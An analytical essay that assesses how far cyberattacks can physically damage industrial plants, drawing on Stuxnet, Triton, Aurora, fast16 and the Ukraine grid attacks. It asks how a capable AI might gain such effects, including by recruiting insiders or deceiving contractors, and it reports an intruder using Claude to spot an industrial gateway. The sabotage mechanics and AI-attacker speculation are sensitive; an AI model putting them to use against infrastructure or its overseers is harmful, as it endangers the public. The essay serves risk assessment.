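In February 2024, CISA and the FBI reported that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that US officials link to China, had been inside US infrastructure networks, including those of water and wastewater systems, for at least five years. The agencies believe the group was preparing to disrupt services in a crisis, such as a war over Taiwan. China also got into a water system in Guam, according to US intelligence agencies cited in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Water systems are ripe for cyberattacks, experts warn after suspected Iranian hacks* (2026). Microsoft detected that intrusion in late 2022.

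Volt Typhoon's five years of quiet access are the best evidence that an intruder can stay inside many organisations' networks for a long time. A patient AI might do the same, and it could watch more networks by running more copies of itself. But because Volt Typhoon never tried to cause an outage, outsiders can't tell whether it could have caused a serious one on the day it chose or whether its commands would have done less than it expected.

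Using access also makes it harder to keep. The July intruders revealed themselves as soon as they locked the operators out, and within days federal agencies were telling utilities across the country to take their PLCs off the internet. An intruder that stays hidden keeps its access longer, but it gains no physical force while it waits, and the owner may replace the equipment or find the intrusion in the meantime.

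### Cheap access and local effects

The first premise, that access is often easy to gain, is correct. The July intruders needed no superhuman skill, and better AI hacking would not have made a factory-default password much easier to guess. Hammer expects AI mainly to help attackers work faster and for longer, which would let them try far more sites at once.

In an extreme case, an AI might repeat the July attack on every exposed Rockwell controller in the United States. Censys counted 2,945, roughly 30 times the number of systems CISA said intruders had targeted that month. Even if each controller belonged to a different water system, which is very unlikely, they would account for under 2% of the country's more than 150,000 water and wastewater systems. Thousands of simultaneous faults would still be much harder to handle than a hundred. Utilities that had cut their crews because they could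 run their plants remotely might struggle to run them by hand, and many utilities might call the same contractor for help.

So far, these attacks have usually caused local disruptions that staff ended within hours or days. In written testimony quoted in Report's *US warns of increased Iranian cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026), Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin described Iran's past attacks as local, with little harm done to the weakly defended industrial sites they hit. He also warned that weak security could have devastating consequences. To cause such consequences, intruders would need to reach a process that could do serious harm and know which commands would make it do so.

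## Stuxnet and the cost of destroying machines by software

The makers of Stuxnet had both the access and the knowledge. Their malware altered industrial controllers at Iran's Natanz plant, and it remains the most fully documented case of software breaking machines. A Belarusian antivirus company found it in 2010. *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, a 2026 article in journalist Kim Zetter's newsletter Zero Day, attributes Stuxnet to the United States and Israel.

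Natanz enriched uranium in gas centrifuges, whose tall rotors spin uranium gas at very high speed to separate the lighter atoms from the heavier ones. Iran linked them in groups of 164. *To Kill a Centrifuge*, by the control-system specialist Ralph Langner (2013), traces Iran's model to a European design from around 1970 that the Pakistani trafficker A. Q. Khan had stolen. The rotors broke constantly. Iran tolerated the failures because it could make centrifuges faster than they crashed, and it built a protection system that closed valves around a failing centrifuge so that the rest of the group could keep running.

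### How the code reached the rotors

Natanz kept its control systems off the internet, so somebody had to carry the code inside. Zero Day reports that a Dutch mole installed it in autumn 2007. That fits the dates in *Stuxnet 0.5*, in which McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues studied the oldest known version. They found that it spread only through the project files engineers use to program Siemens controllers, so somebody had to open an infected file before it could spread further.

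A version from 2009 could also copy itself across local networks and onto USB sticks. Langner thinks the attackers added this because they had lost direct contact with the people who could take the code to the plant. They infected contractors' computers instead. A contractor's laptop was much easier to break into than Natanz, and sooner or later the contractor would carry it past the guards and connect it to the plant's controllers.

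The contractors had other clients, and through them Stuxnet reached roughly 100,000 computers around the world. It altered a controller only if the configuration matched the one at Natanz, a check designed to leave machinery at other sites alone. Even at Natanz, the first version did nothing to the centrifuges until the process met very specific conditions.

Both versions damaged centrifuges by straining their rotors. The first closed valves to trap gas inside the centrifuges and kept the relief valves shut, which raised the pressure. The second drove the rotors faster than normal and, at another time, slowed them almost to a stop before bringing them back up to speed. A rotor vibrates as it passes through certain speeds, and it can break each time it does.

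Falliere, O Murchu and Chien (2011), in *W32.Stuxnet Dossier*, an analysis for the security firm Symantec, describe Stuxnet's final goal as reprogramming the controllers and hiding the changes from the operators. The two versions used different methods to hide them. The first recorded a short stretch of normal sensor readings and replayed it during the attack, so the process looked normal to the operators. The original control program also received the replayed readings and kept running, but it had no effect on the valves. Langner (2011) reported that Symantec had confirmed this part of his analysis.

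Most accounts say the second version made the same recording, but according to Langner it only suspended the original program. Any screen showing the rotors' speed would have stopped updating, but the frozen number looked right because centrifuges normally run at a constant speed.

The sound was harder to hide. Langner points out that experienced staff would have heard 164 centrifuges slow nearly to a stop and speed up again if they had taken off their ear protection in the hall.

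### Damage kept low on purpose

The attackers could have destroyed far more centrifuges than they did. Langner calculates that the first version could have destroyed hundreds for each infected controller if it had let the pressure keep rising. Instead, it monitored the pressure and the state of the centrifuges so that it could stop before that happened. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington group that studies nuclear proliferation, reports in *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) that this version attacked only six of the 18 linked groups in a section of the plant. The Institute does not know why, but notes that such an attack could have damaged many centrifuges without making the operators suspicious.

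The second version left the plant's protection system working, although the attackers already had code that could interfere with it. When a rotor broke, the system isolated that centrifuge, and the engineers had to work out why so many were breaking. Langner calls Stuxnet a "low-yield weapon", meant to shorten the centrifuges' lives and make Iran's engineers doubt that they understood their own plant.

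### What the attackers had to supply

McDonald and colleagues found that development of Stuxnet had begun by November 2005, two years before the first known release. Zero Day reports that the attackers registered the internet addresses they would use to communicate with the malware that same month. In early 2006, they showed in a test in the United States that the sabotage worked. President George W. Bush saw the results and approved the operation.

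Langner infers from the code that the attackers must have tested it on a group of working centrifuges of the model Iran used, running with real uranium hexafluoride. Changes in pressure and speed affect a centrifuge full of gas quite differently from an empty one. Few organisations other than governments could obtain such a setup.

The attackers also needed detailed knowledge of Natanz. The pressure attack had to fool several kinds of sensor and smaller controller at once, because any one of them could have raised an alarm or relieved the pressure. Langner thinks nobody could have learned enough about the plant from its network traffic and computer settings alone. He suspects the work drew on people who had earlier sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme by supplying it with faulty equipment.

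This knowledge could go out of date. Iran later changed the number of centrifuges and stages in each group, and Langner thinks changes of that kind would have made the pressure attack useless. The more closely the attackers fitted the code to the plant, the more easily a routine engineering change could defeat it, even if nobody suspected an intrusion.

Breaking into the computers took skill too. Falliere and colleagues list previously unknown software flaws, ways to evade antivirus programs, and the first known rootkit (software that conceals an intruder's changes) for a PLC. At the controllers, however, the attackers used functions that the manufacturer had built in for its customers, so they needed no secret flaw.

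Langner estimates that well over half of the development cost went into hiding the attack. An intruder who doesn't mind being noticed could therefore spend much less. But saboteurs who want to keep damaging the same plant for years, as Stuxnet's creators did, need its owner to keep blaming the damage on something other than sabotage.

### A thousand centrifuges

Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, found from international inspectors' reports that Iran had removed and replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, which implied that these had broken. Inspectors had counted a peak of 8,692 installed centrifuges in November 2009, according to The Christian Science Monitor, so the loss was about 11.5% of those installed. That is well below the one-fifth quoted in the 2014 forum debate, but it would be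 a larger share of the centrifuges that were running, which Langner puts at about 4,000 in the summer of 2010.

Iran also had about 5,000 spare centrifuges that summer, or five for every one it was estimated to have lost. Langner thinks Stuxnet set Iran back two years, and he argues that destroying every working centrifuge at once would not have set it back any longer. He compares this with Pakistan, which still built a nuclear bomb after an earthquake destroyed 4,000 of its centrifuges in 1981.

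The damage barely showed in Iran's output of enriched uranium. The Institute for Science and International Security, quoted in Iran Times, found that Stuxnet delayed the centrifuge programme at Natanz in 2010 and helped to slow its expansion, but did not stop or even delay the build-up of low-enriched uranium. In November 2010 the Institute (2010) had cautioned that totals covering several months might conceal a shorter drop.

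Iran caused some of the delay itself by shutting down many groups of centrifuges for months as a precaution. The Institute thinks this probably prevented further damage. The gas pipeline operators made a similar choice when they stopped pumping after ransomware attacks.

These findings are consistent with Langner's two-year estimate, because a plant that expands more slowly than planned still adds to its stockpile every month. But the estimate depends on a guess about how fast Iran would have expanded otherwise, which is hard to know because its centrifuges were so unreliable.

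### Whether Stuxnet worked

Nobody outside Iran has shown how many of the 1,000 centrifuges Stuxnet broke. Albright and colleagues wrote only that Stuxnet could have caused the breakage, because this centrifuge model often failed anyway and was already having problems at the time. Langner concedes that the problems in the inspectors' reports could in theory have had another cause, and that no information exists on how many controllers the malware infected.

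Ivanka Barzashka argued in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013) that the evidence of damage from Stuxnet was circumstantial and inconclusive, and that the attack may on balance have helped Iran.

The usual reply is that Barzashka and other sceptics are judging Stuxnet by a goal its makers did not have. Zero Day says they aimed to slow enrichment long enough to bring Iran back to negotiations, and that the malware kept doing harm after its discovery because engineers suspected sabotage behind every glitch. Stuxnet's design supports this reply, since code meant for maximum destruction would not have stopped itself early. The aim also makes success very hard to measure. If the attackers wanted the damage to look like ordinary breakage, the inspectors' figures would look much the same whether Stuxnet had broken most of the centrifuges or only a few.

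The delay helped the attackers only because they could put pressure on Iran in other ways while it lasted. The United States and Israel have since bombed Iranian nuclear sites, but Zero Day notes that even these attacks have not completely eliminated the programme.

In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), Lindsay disputes what he calls the Cyber Revolution thesis, which many officials and scholars then held. The thesis claims that the internet gives weaker countries an advantage over stronger ones, that attack is becoming easier and defence harder, and that anonymous attackers cannot be deterred. Lindsay argues that Stuxnet supports the opposite conclusion. Turning code into a weapon that damages a plant is so complex that attack is harder, and defence more feasible, than the thesis claims. He concludes that cyberattacks add a little to the power of countries that are already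 strong, and that they appeal most to governments when deterrence is working. For a later talk at the Hertie School in Berlin, he proposed treating Stuxnet as part of two decades of covert campaigns.

Lindsay's argument applies to an AI that has only network access. Such an AI might be far more skilled than any government's hackers, but it would lack the laboratories, agents and diplomats that Stuxnet's makers had.

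Langner would object that Natanz is a poor guide to the resources an attack elsewhere would need. It was a secret plant with a unique control system, and its attackers insisted on staying hidden. Ordinary power stations and chemical plants use standard products from a few manufacturers, often in nearly identical configurations, and an attacker can hire engineers who already know them. An attacker could also accept a cruder, less reliable attack in order to hit many sites at once. Once experts have worked out a method, programmers can package it as a tool for less skilled attackers.

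The July 2026 attacks on American water systems support the point about scale, but they broke very little. An attack on an Israeli food producer is a better example of destroying machines cheaply. According to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how*, an intruder destroyed the plant's refrigeration compressors by flooding them with liquid carbon dioxide. Profero, the security firm that handled the response, attributes the attack to a group directed by the Iranian state. The intruder had to know how refrigeration works, but thousands of technicians know that too, and practising such an attack would not require uranium. Engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system, partly because the replacement compressors did not match the originals.

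The cost of breaking a machine depends heavily on how common the machine is and how much the attacker cares about being found out. Lindsay's conclusion holds best for rare, well-guarded processes and less well for a compressor that any trained technician could ruin, though the damage in that case was also much smaller.

### fast16

A second piece of sabotage code from the same years shows a similar pattern of costs. In April 2026, the security firm SentinelOne described malware called fast16, which dates to 2005 (The Hacker News, 2026). It corrupted high-precision calculations in engineering software. The researchers found that it also spread by itself, so that computers across a whole facility would produce the same wrong answers.

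Symantec's *Fast16* (2026) identified two of the malware's targets as LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, commercial programs that engineers use to simulate car crashes, explosions and the behaviour of materials. The malware acted only during simulations of high explosives, and Symantec concludes from the conditions the malware checked that the attackers were targeting nuclear weapons research. David Albright, president of the Institute for Science and International Security, told Zero Day that the timing and the focus on uranium point to Iran.

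The false results made it appear that the explosives had not compressed the uranium core enough to start a nuclear explosion. Engineers might then redesign a device that had nothing wrong with it. Rerunning the simulation, even on another computer, would produce another false failure. Unlike Stuxnet, which hid real damage behind normal readings, fast16 showed failures that had not happened and didn't need to interfere with physical machinery.

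Even so, its makers had to know which calculations matter in a weapon simulation and how to alter them without making the results absurd. Symantec calls such expertise unusual in any era and very unusual in 2005.

The attackers also needed information from inside the target. The malware contains separate code for up to ten versions of the simulation software, and the attackers added support for at least one older version after a newer one. Symantec suspects that the engineers had gone back to the older version when their results looked wrong, and that the attackers adapted the malware to match. Zero Day raises the possibility that the attackers were receiving continuing intelligence about when the engineers switched versions.

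This malware's effect is even less certain than Stuxnet's. Albright thinks the engineers would have noticed bad results without suspecting the computer, and would have lost time and morale. Symantec thinks an expert might have seen that the altered numbers didn't fit the rest of the simulation. Nobody knows whether the victims ever found the malware, or how much time they lost.

### What an AI could work out for itself

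A more capable AI could take over much of the mental work in both operations, since finding flaws in office software, writing the code and disguising it can all be done on a computer. AI has already helped analyze such code. According to Zero Day, SentinelOne's researchers had fast16 from 2019 and tried for years to decipher it before they used AI to work out what it was for.

An AI could also learn a lot about a secret plant from public images. Iranian television had broadcast film of the control rooms and centrifuge hall at Natanz, and official photographs from a presidential visit in 2008 showed the operators' screens. Langner had not expected to be able to learn the plant's design, but his team went through this material frame by frame and reconstructed the piping, the layout of the linked groups of centrifuges, and many of the sensors and valves.

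An AI could examine every published image of every plant in this way. But Langner's team knew what to look for because they already had the attack code, and they still had to guess at some of the parts. An attacker working from television footage would not know which guesses were wrong, or what the owner had changed since the filming.

General engineering knowledge is easier still for an AI to supply. Help Net Security describes an intruder who broke into the office network of the water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, with the help of Anthropic's AI model Claude. The intruder was only looking for data to steal, but Claude recognised an industrial gateway on the network as a valuable target. Recognising a gateway doesn't require knowing how to damage the pumps behind it, so the article goes too far when it treats this recognition as what most attackers lack. An attempt to get through the gateway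 by guessing passwords failed, and investigators found no sign that the intruder ever saw the equipment behind it.

Testing is harder to replace. An AI could simulate a centrifuge in great detail, and for a common pump or compressor the manufacturer's data might make the simulation good enough. But the rotors at Natanz were old, uneven and unreliable, and even with the code and years to study it, Langner could not say whether the first burst of extra speed would have broken them. Without measurements from real rotors, a simulation would have the same uncertainty. An AI might pay a laboratory to take the measurements, but for this process the laboratory would need centrifuges and uranium gas, and governments watch closely for people trying to buy either.

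Someone also has to carry the malware into an isolated plant, either a spy who knows what is on the USB stick or a contractor who doesn't. A persuasive AI with money might recruit the spy or deceive the contractor, but it would then have to wait for that person's next visit. If the owner has connected the controllers to the internet, the AI could deliver the malware without anyone carrying it in.

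An attacker also needs to find out what the code has done. At a connected plant, an AI could read the same sensors as the operators and adjust its commands, though each failed attempt might alert them. Stuxnet's makers had to rely on reports that the malware sent when an infected computer happened to go online. In August 2010 Iran's national telecommunications provider blocked the servers that received those reports. The code already on the controllers could keep running, but its makers could no longer adjust it and had never been able to switch it off.

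## Why commands sent to a controller often do no lasting damage

Most commands that intruders send to a controller do little lasting harm. Stuxnet's makers studied one plant for years before they damaged anything in it, and most intruders know far less about the equipment they reach. Some of their commands change nothing important. A relief valve or safety system may cancel the effects of others, or a worker may reverse them an hour later. An attacker can cause large physical effects over a network only by choosing commands that matter and getting past the safety equipment and the workers.

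### Finding the command that would do harm

Industrial control systems have a reputation for being both very easy and nearly impossible to attack. Green, Krotofil and Abbasi (2017), in *On the Significance of Process Comprehension for Conducting Targeted ICS Attacks*, trace the contradiction to two kinds of attack. Causing some disruption is easy, because most industrial devices have few built-in defences. Making a process do one particular harmful thing, without the operators noticing in time to stop it, requires process knowledge, which they call process comprehension.

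To find out what that involves, they built a small water system in a laboratory and tried to flood one of its tanks. The system had a PLC, an operator screen, a database of past readings and a separate unit that reported to remote operators. Even in a system this small, no single device held all the information an attacker would need.

Part of the difficulty is working out which identifier belongs to which piece of equipment. A controller stores every sensor reading and command under an identifier, which may be a bare code. Engineers can add readable names such as "Valve 2" and comments that explain the program, but these may exist only on the engineers' own computers. An intruder who copies an unlabelled program from the controller can see that one value switches another on, but can't tell which pump or valve either value belongs to. Green and colleagues count matching codes to equipment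 among the slowest parts of the work.

As at the example town's tank, many values don't affect the process, and the control program may overwrite one that does. Suppose a plant's controllers hold 1,000 values, and breaking a certain machine requires changing two particular ones together. There are 499,500 possible pairs, so an intruder trying them in random order would need about 250,000 attempts on average, and operators would notice the strange behaviour long before that. A serious attacker would instead rely heavily on the plant's documents to find the right pair.

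The control program may also omit some mechanical parts. The laboratory system had check valves, which let water flow in only one direction whatever the PLC commands. An attacker could learn about them from the piping diagram, but perhaps not from the program.

Green and colleagues conclude that an attacker would have to gather this knowledge again for each site, because two water treatment works that do the same job differ in size, equipment, age and settings. The one exception they allow is a simple attack that knocks a common device off the network, which can work at every site that has the device. The attacks on American water systems in July 2026 followed this pattern.

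The experiment is better evidence of what an attacker must know than of how hard that is to learn, because the researchers had built the plant and already knew how it worked. They did not measure how long an outsider would take to learn this.

### ZionSiphon

ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water plants and named by the security firm Darktrace, is sometimes cited as proof that process knowledge is scarce. According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Detect ZionSiphon Malware* (2026), the first known sample dates from 29 June 2025, five days after that month's war between Israel and Iran ended, and its sabotage features target chlorine and water pressure. Text in the code suggests that anti-Israel hackers wrote it, and SecurityWeek's *ZionSiphon Malware Targets ICS in Water Facilities* reports that one hidden message refers to poisoning the population.

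ZionSiphon deletes itself before attempting any sabotage, because its makers wanted it to run only in Israel and made a mistake in the code that checks its location. Help Net Security reports that the sabotage function was also unfinished. It only adds some text to a settings file, and the code for communicating with industrial devices is incomplete. The part that spreads through USB sticks is the only one that works properly.

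Help Net Security overstates the role of knowledge of machinery when it concludes that this accounts for the whole difference between ZionSiphon and the attack on the Israeli food plant. ZionSiphon's faulty location check is an ordinary programming mistake, and a better programmer, or an AI that writes code, could correct it without knowing anything about water treatment. The unfinished sabotage function is better evidence that the makers lacked knowledge of the machinery, although they might have meant to finish it later.

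*ZionSiphon OT Malware First Attempts?*, an analysis by another security company, DomainTools, gives the makers more credit. It describes the design as coherent and deliberate, and points to the malware's many terms for desalination, chlorine dosing and salinity, though most of them would be in a textbook. DomainTools also says the malware may have been partly a psychological operation, in which case it might have served its purpose by frightening people.

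Darktrace thinks a working version could have done real damage by raising chlorine levels and pressure. It would still have had to get past any safeguards the plant had against this, such as a dosing pump too small to deliver a harmful amount or a separate chlorine monitor.

### Protection that does not depend on the control program

The Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, has been collecting examples of protections like these in a public database. *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report* (Ginter, Hale and Walhof, 2026) describes entries such as plugs that melt when a vessel gets too hot, spring-loaded brakes that engage when the power fails, ratchets that prevent backward movement, and flywheels that smooth out sudden changes in speed. The report calls many of these devices "unhackable" because they contain no software for an intruder to alter.

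The description is fair for a melting plug, because the plug melts at the same temperature however the intruder got in. But the database also lists one-way network hardware similar to a data diode, and Ginter works for Waterfall Security Solutions, which sells that kind of product. Such hardware blocks commands arriving over one network connection, but it doesn't stop an attack from a contractor's infected laptop inside the plant.

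Even a purely mechanical safety device protects only against the danger it was designed for. Cooling Post's *Cyber attacker targets refrigeration plant* reports that in the May 2026 attack on the Israeli food plant, the intruder changed the refrigeration system's operating settings and safety limits, and pressure rose until the relief valves opened and vented the carbon dioxide into the air. Relief valves keep pipes and vessels from bursting, but they could not keep liquid out of the compressors, and three compressors were destroyed.

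The safety limits failed because they were settings in the same controllers that ran the refrigeration. An intruder who could change the temperature could also change the limits. Limits of this kind guard against faults and operators' mistakes, but do little to stop someone who has taken over the controller.

### Triton

A separate safety system should be a stronger barrier, but in 2017 intruders got into one at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Their malware, Triton, could reprogram the controllers meant to shut the plant down in an emergency. The US government later linked the attack to a Russian state research institute.

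Twice, in June and in August, the safety controllers detected a fault while the intruders were tampering with them and shut down part of the plant. Safety controllers are designed to do this when they may no longer be working reliably. After the June shutdown, the staff found no sign of an attack and restarted the plant, so the intruders kept their access for another two months. Investigators discovered the malware only after the August shutdown.

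Nobody knows for certain what the intruders meant to do next. To cause an explosion or a release of toxic gas, they would have had to disable the safety system and also push the process into a dangerous state through the ordinary controls. Any relief valves and rupture discs would still have been in place.

Triton is still the most worrying of these cases. The intruders had reached the last layer of protection that runs on software, and they were discovered because they made a mistake that a more careful attacker might have avoided. The key switch on the controllers might have stopped them, but someone at the plant had left it in the position that allows changes to the program.

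### Aurora

An attacker can also use a protective device to break the machine. In March 2007, engineers at the Idaho National Laboratory destroyed a 27-ton diesel generator in a test called Aurora, carried out for the US Department of Homeland Security.

Every generator on a power grid turns in step with the others. If one is disconnected, it begins to drift out of step, and if it is then reconnected at the wrong moment, the grid abruptly forces its rotor back into step, which strains the shaft and windings. In the test, a digital protective relay controlled the generator's connection to the grid, and the engineers used it to disconnect and reconnect the generator several times. After about three minutes, including pauses to inspect the damage, the generator was smoking and unusable.

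The Aurora test showed that commands alone could destroy heavy electrical equipment. Much of the force came from the grid, so the attackers only needed a way to misdirect it. An overflow pipe or a fuse limits how much energy reaches a machine, but a generator has to be connected to a source of enormous power to work.

The test was a poor guide to how often an outsider could do the same, because the engineers chose the generator, knew its wiring and protection, and had nobody trying to stop them. Owners can also install equipment that prevents a generator from reconnecting until it is back in step with the grid, though this helps against an intruder only if the intruder can't reprogram that equipment too.

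### Machines that cannot safely stop

Triton ended harmlessly because a petrochemical plant has a safe state that its safety system can bring it to. A blast furnace is harder to stop because it holds a large mass of molten iron, which can solidify inside if the furnace cools in an uncontrolled way.

In December 2014, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security reported an attack on an unnamed German steel mill. The intruders used deceptive emails to get into the office network and moved from there into the production network. Parts of the control system failed more and more often, until the operators could no longer shut down a blast furnace normally. The agency described the damage as massive.

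Little else is publicly known. The agency did not name the mill or give a date, a cost or a repair time. It said the attackers knew industrial controls in detail, but did not establish that they meant to damage the furnace. They may have been exploring the network or trying to stop production, and damaged the furnace without intending to because the process could not tolerate a loss of control.

If so, the case weakens the argument that an intruder must understand a process to damage it. Ruining a compressor on purpose requires an understanding of refrigeration, but an intruder might wreck a furnace by accident. Only some processes are this fragile, and their owners have strong reasons to prepare for failed controls, since power cuts and software faults can cause them too.

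### People who notice and intervene

An intruder who steals data can hide the theft by erasing the logs. Green and colleagues point out that this does not hide an attack on a physical process, because people will notice that the plant is not running normally. Unless the damage is immediate, the attacker has to deceive the operators until it occurs.

Staff at the Israeli food plant noticed that the cold rooms and freezers were warming up and called in refrigeration engineers. The engineers expected a mechanical fault but found that someone had reprogrammed the controllers and changed the login, which locked them out. According to Cooling Post, the intruder had changed only settings on the older of the plant's two refrigeration systems, and the engineers had it working again the same night. On the newer one, the intruder had also erased the record of which wire led to which sensor, valve or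 compressor. The engineers had to trace each wire through the electrical panel and set up the controller from scratch, which took days.

Operators at a Polish heat and power plant recovered much faster. On the morning of 29 December 2025, an intruder shut down the plant's steam turbine and process water treatment system. The plant supplies heat to about 50,000 people, and none of its customers lost heat or electricity, according to *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, a report by Poland's national cyberattack response team, CERT Polska. The operators reset the controllers and loaded saved copies of their programs. The intruder was still in the network when they began, at about half past seven, and remained there for more than two and a half hours.

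Those operators did not know they were under attack. Maintenance was under way, so staff at the plant assumed that a contractor's engineers had made a mistake, and reported the stoppage only for information. People can often repair the effects of an attack without knowing its cause. But an intruder whom nobody suspects can stay and try again, as happened in Saudi Arabia.

People can intervene only if the process is slow enough. The example town has eight hours before its tank runs dry, and food in a failed cold room takes hours to spoil, but the Aurora generator was wrecked in minutes. Spilled molten steel leaves even less time to react. In June 2022 a group calling itself Predatory Sparrow said it had attacked three Iranian steelmakers, and published security-camera footage that appeared to show molten steel pouring onto a plant floor and starting a fire. Many observers suspect that the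 group has links to Israel.

The footage does not show how much equipment the fire ruined. One of the companies, Khuzestan Steel, stopped production, and its chief executive said that it had prevented damage to its production lines. Neither side is a neutral source, since the group had reason to make the attack look devastating and the company to play it down. The video shows workers leaving the area shortly before the spill, and the group said it had taken care not to hurt anyone. If that is true, the attackers could watch the plant floor and time the spill, which is much more control than most intruders have had.

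### Counting attacks with physical consequences

These cases are famous partly because they are rare. The most useful count comes from Waterfall and ICS STRIVE, a public collection of industrial incidents. Ginter and colleagues list 57 attacks with physical consequences worldwide in 2025, down from 76 in 2024.

The researchers included an attack only if it was deliberate and publicly reported, and if they agreed with high confidence that it met their criteria. It also had to affect manufacturing, building automation, heavy industry or critical infrastructure, including transport. They counted late deliveries and lost production as physical consequences, along with broken equipment, injuries and pollution. An attack qualified even if the intruders reached only the office computers, as long as production suffered. The list therefore includes a maker of crystal awards whose orders ran late,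 and pedestrian crossings in Silicon Valley that played fake recordings.

None of the 57 entries records the destruction of industrial machinery. The closest case is a container ship that ran aground in the Red Sea after someone interfered with its satellite positioning without breaking into a controller. In another case, Russian food producers had to throw away perishable goods because an attack disabled a government tracking system.

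Ginter and colleagues attribute roughly 30% of stoppages in earlier years to compromised control systems, 30% to owners who shut down as a precaution, 30% to production that depended on disabled office systems, and 10% to trouble at a supplier or customer. They do not say how many of the 2025 stoppages were precautions, and about 65% of the public reports gave too little detail to show how the attack had affected operations.

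Ginter's *Consequential OT Breaches Dropped in 2025* says that all 57 attacks caused "real-world damage". In most cases, this damage was lost time and money rather than broken machines. Jaguar Land Rover's factories stopped for up to five weeks because the company could not order parts without its business software. The estimated cost to the British economy was as much as $2.5 billion. A German maker of paper napkins went bankrupt after three weeks without production.

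The few entries in which intruders did change a machine's controls are much less costly. At a Norwegian dam, intruders released an extra 497 litres of water a second for four hours. That was about 7,200 cubic metres, enough to fill the example town's tank more than 14 times, but the extra flow was only 2.5% of what the river below could carry. Intruders also stopped a small Polish hydroelectric plant and upset the water pressure at a Canadian utility.

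Peterson (2026), in *Number of Cyber Incidents With a Physical Impact Down in 2025*, attributes most of the fall in the total to ransomware attacks, which dropped from 45 in 2024 to 23 in 2025. Peterson also warns against reading much into percentages when the numbers are so small. Attacks by states and hacktivists (amateurs with a political cause) doubled, but only from seven to 14, and those by states fell from six to three.

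The true number is certainly higher. Ginter and colleagues left out incidents they could not confirm, and expect that many in war zones and censored countries went unreported. They doubt that many serious attacks remain hidden, partly because a blackout or a closed factory is hard to conceal. They also cite a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, in which only about ten of 330 people reported an incident in the past year that had degraded or stopped an engineering system.

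An attacker can hide the cause of a breakdown much more easily than the breakdown itself. Staff at both the Saudi plant and the Polish plant at first mistook an attack for an ordinary fault, and Stuxnet relied on its victims making the same mistake. CERT Polska took more than three months to work out what had happened at the heat and power plant, and it investigated only because it knew of similar attacks on the same day. A broken pump at a small utility would be unlikely to get such attention. The count may therefore miss some cases of destroyed equipment, though there is no good way to estimate how many.

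### Stolen plans and restraint

Security analysts have several reasons to doubt that destructive attacks will stay rare. Dragos, another firm that sells protection for industrial systems, reported in 2026 that several hacking groups had begun studying how to disrupt physical processes and were copying configuration files and alarm data from plants they had hacked. Its researchers, quoted in TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*, call this "the removal of the last practical barrier" between access and physical consequences.

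That is an exaggeration, since copying a diagram of a relief valve does not stop the valve from opening. But process knowledge is a weaker obstacle than it first appears. Much of what Green and colleagues needed for their laboratory attack, including drawings, manuals and programs with the engineers' comments, is the kind of material that companies keep on ordinary office computers. An intruder could steal it without entering the plant's own network.

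AI could make such documents more useful. Katell Thielemann, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told TechTarget that hacktivists with almost any motive could now learn about control loops by feeding public drawings and manuals to an AI. AI is well suited to matching thousands of codes to thousands of parts, which is tedious for a person. It would still need details of how a particular plant was wired, which public manuals don't include.

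Independent protection may also be getting weaker, because networked relays, combined safety and control systems, and limits set in software all give an intruder more to reprogram. This is reversible, since an owner who worries about attacks can add older technology such as a relief valve.

Attackers' motives might also explain the rarity of destruction better than their abilities do. Paddy Harrington, an analyst at Forrester, another research firm, argues that criminals want money and that hurting people is bad for business, while governments know that their victims could respond in kind. Ginter and colleagues add that a government team normally uses the least advanced tool that will work, because an advanced one loses its value once defenders have seen it. If so, past attacks show only the minimum that states can do. An opinion article published by The Christian Science Monitor in 2017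 makes a similar point about a blackout in Ukraine. The attackers disconnected equipment from the grid, which was the first step in the Aurora test, but did not then reconnect it in the way that had destroyed the test's generator.

Restraint is a poor explanation for hacktivists' failures. Hacktivists accounted for 11 of the attacks in 2025. Nothing suggests that the people who opened the Norwegian dam were holding back a more destructive plan. ZionSiphon's makers wrote about poisoning a population, but the program they produced deleted itself. Attackers with the least to lose have generally had little skill, while the most skilled have generally been governments, which have a lot to lose.

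An AI with expert skills and no fear of retaliation would belong to neither group, so we can learn little from counts of past attacks about how often it would try to destroy something or know how to. Those attacks are better evidence of what happens after a knowledgeable attacker sends the commands. The intruder at the Israeli food plant knew how to wreck the refrigeration and evidently meant to. Three compressors broke, the relief valves opened, and by the next morning half of the plant's refrigeration systems were running again.

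## The attacks on Ukraine's power and heat

The attacks on Ukraine are better evidence than an attack on one food plant of what a government's hackers could do with years of practice against a single country. In the best-documented cases between 2015 and 2024, intruders cut off electricity there three times and heating once, and defenders stopped another attempt. Researchers attribute most of these attacks to Sandworm, the hacking unit of Russia's military intelligence service.

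### Three power companies in one afternoon

At about 3:35 p.m. on 23 December 2015, intruders began disconnecting substations belonging to Kyivoblenergo, a regional electricity distributor. They attacked two other regional distributors within 30 minutes, and about 225,000 customers lost power. One customer may be a whole household or business, so more people than that were probably affected. E-ISAC and SANS's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), written for the North American electricity industry, calls these the first publicly acknowledged cyberattacks to cause power outages.

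The attackers prepared for about nine months. In the spring of 2015 they emailed infected documents to the companies' office staff, stole passwords from the office networks and used them to enter the control networks as if they were employees. Each company ran different control software, so the attackers had to learn three systems. E-ISAC and SANS were more impressed by this long study of the victims, and the close coordination it allowed, than by the attackers' tools or technical expertise.

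The intruders caused the blackout by taking over the operators' workstations, locking the operators out and opening circuit breakers through the ordinary control screens. An open breaker disconnects a line without damaging it, so power can flow again once someone closes the breaker. Malware helped the intruders get in and later slowed the recovery, but it did not open the breakers.

The attackers had worked hard to prevent that. They erased computers in the control centres and ruined the devices that carried commands to the substations, so operators who recovered their screens still could not close the breakers remotely. They also interfered with the backup power for the buildings of at least one company and flooded a call centre with thousands of calls. E-ISAC and SANS think the attackers had probably tested how to sabotage the communications devices on their own equipment.

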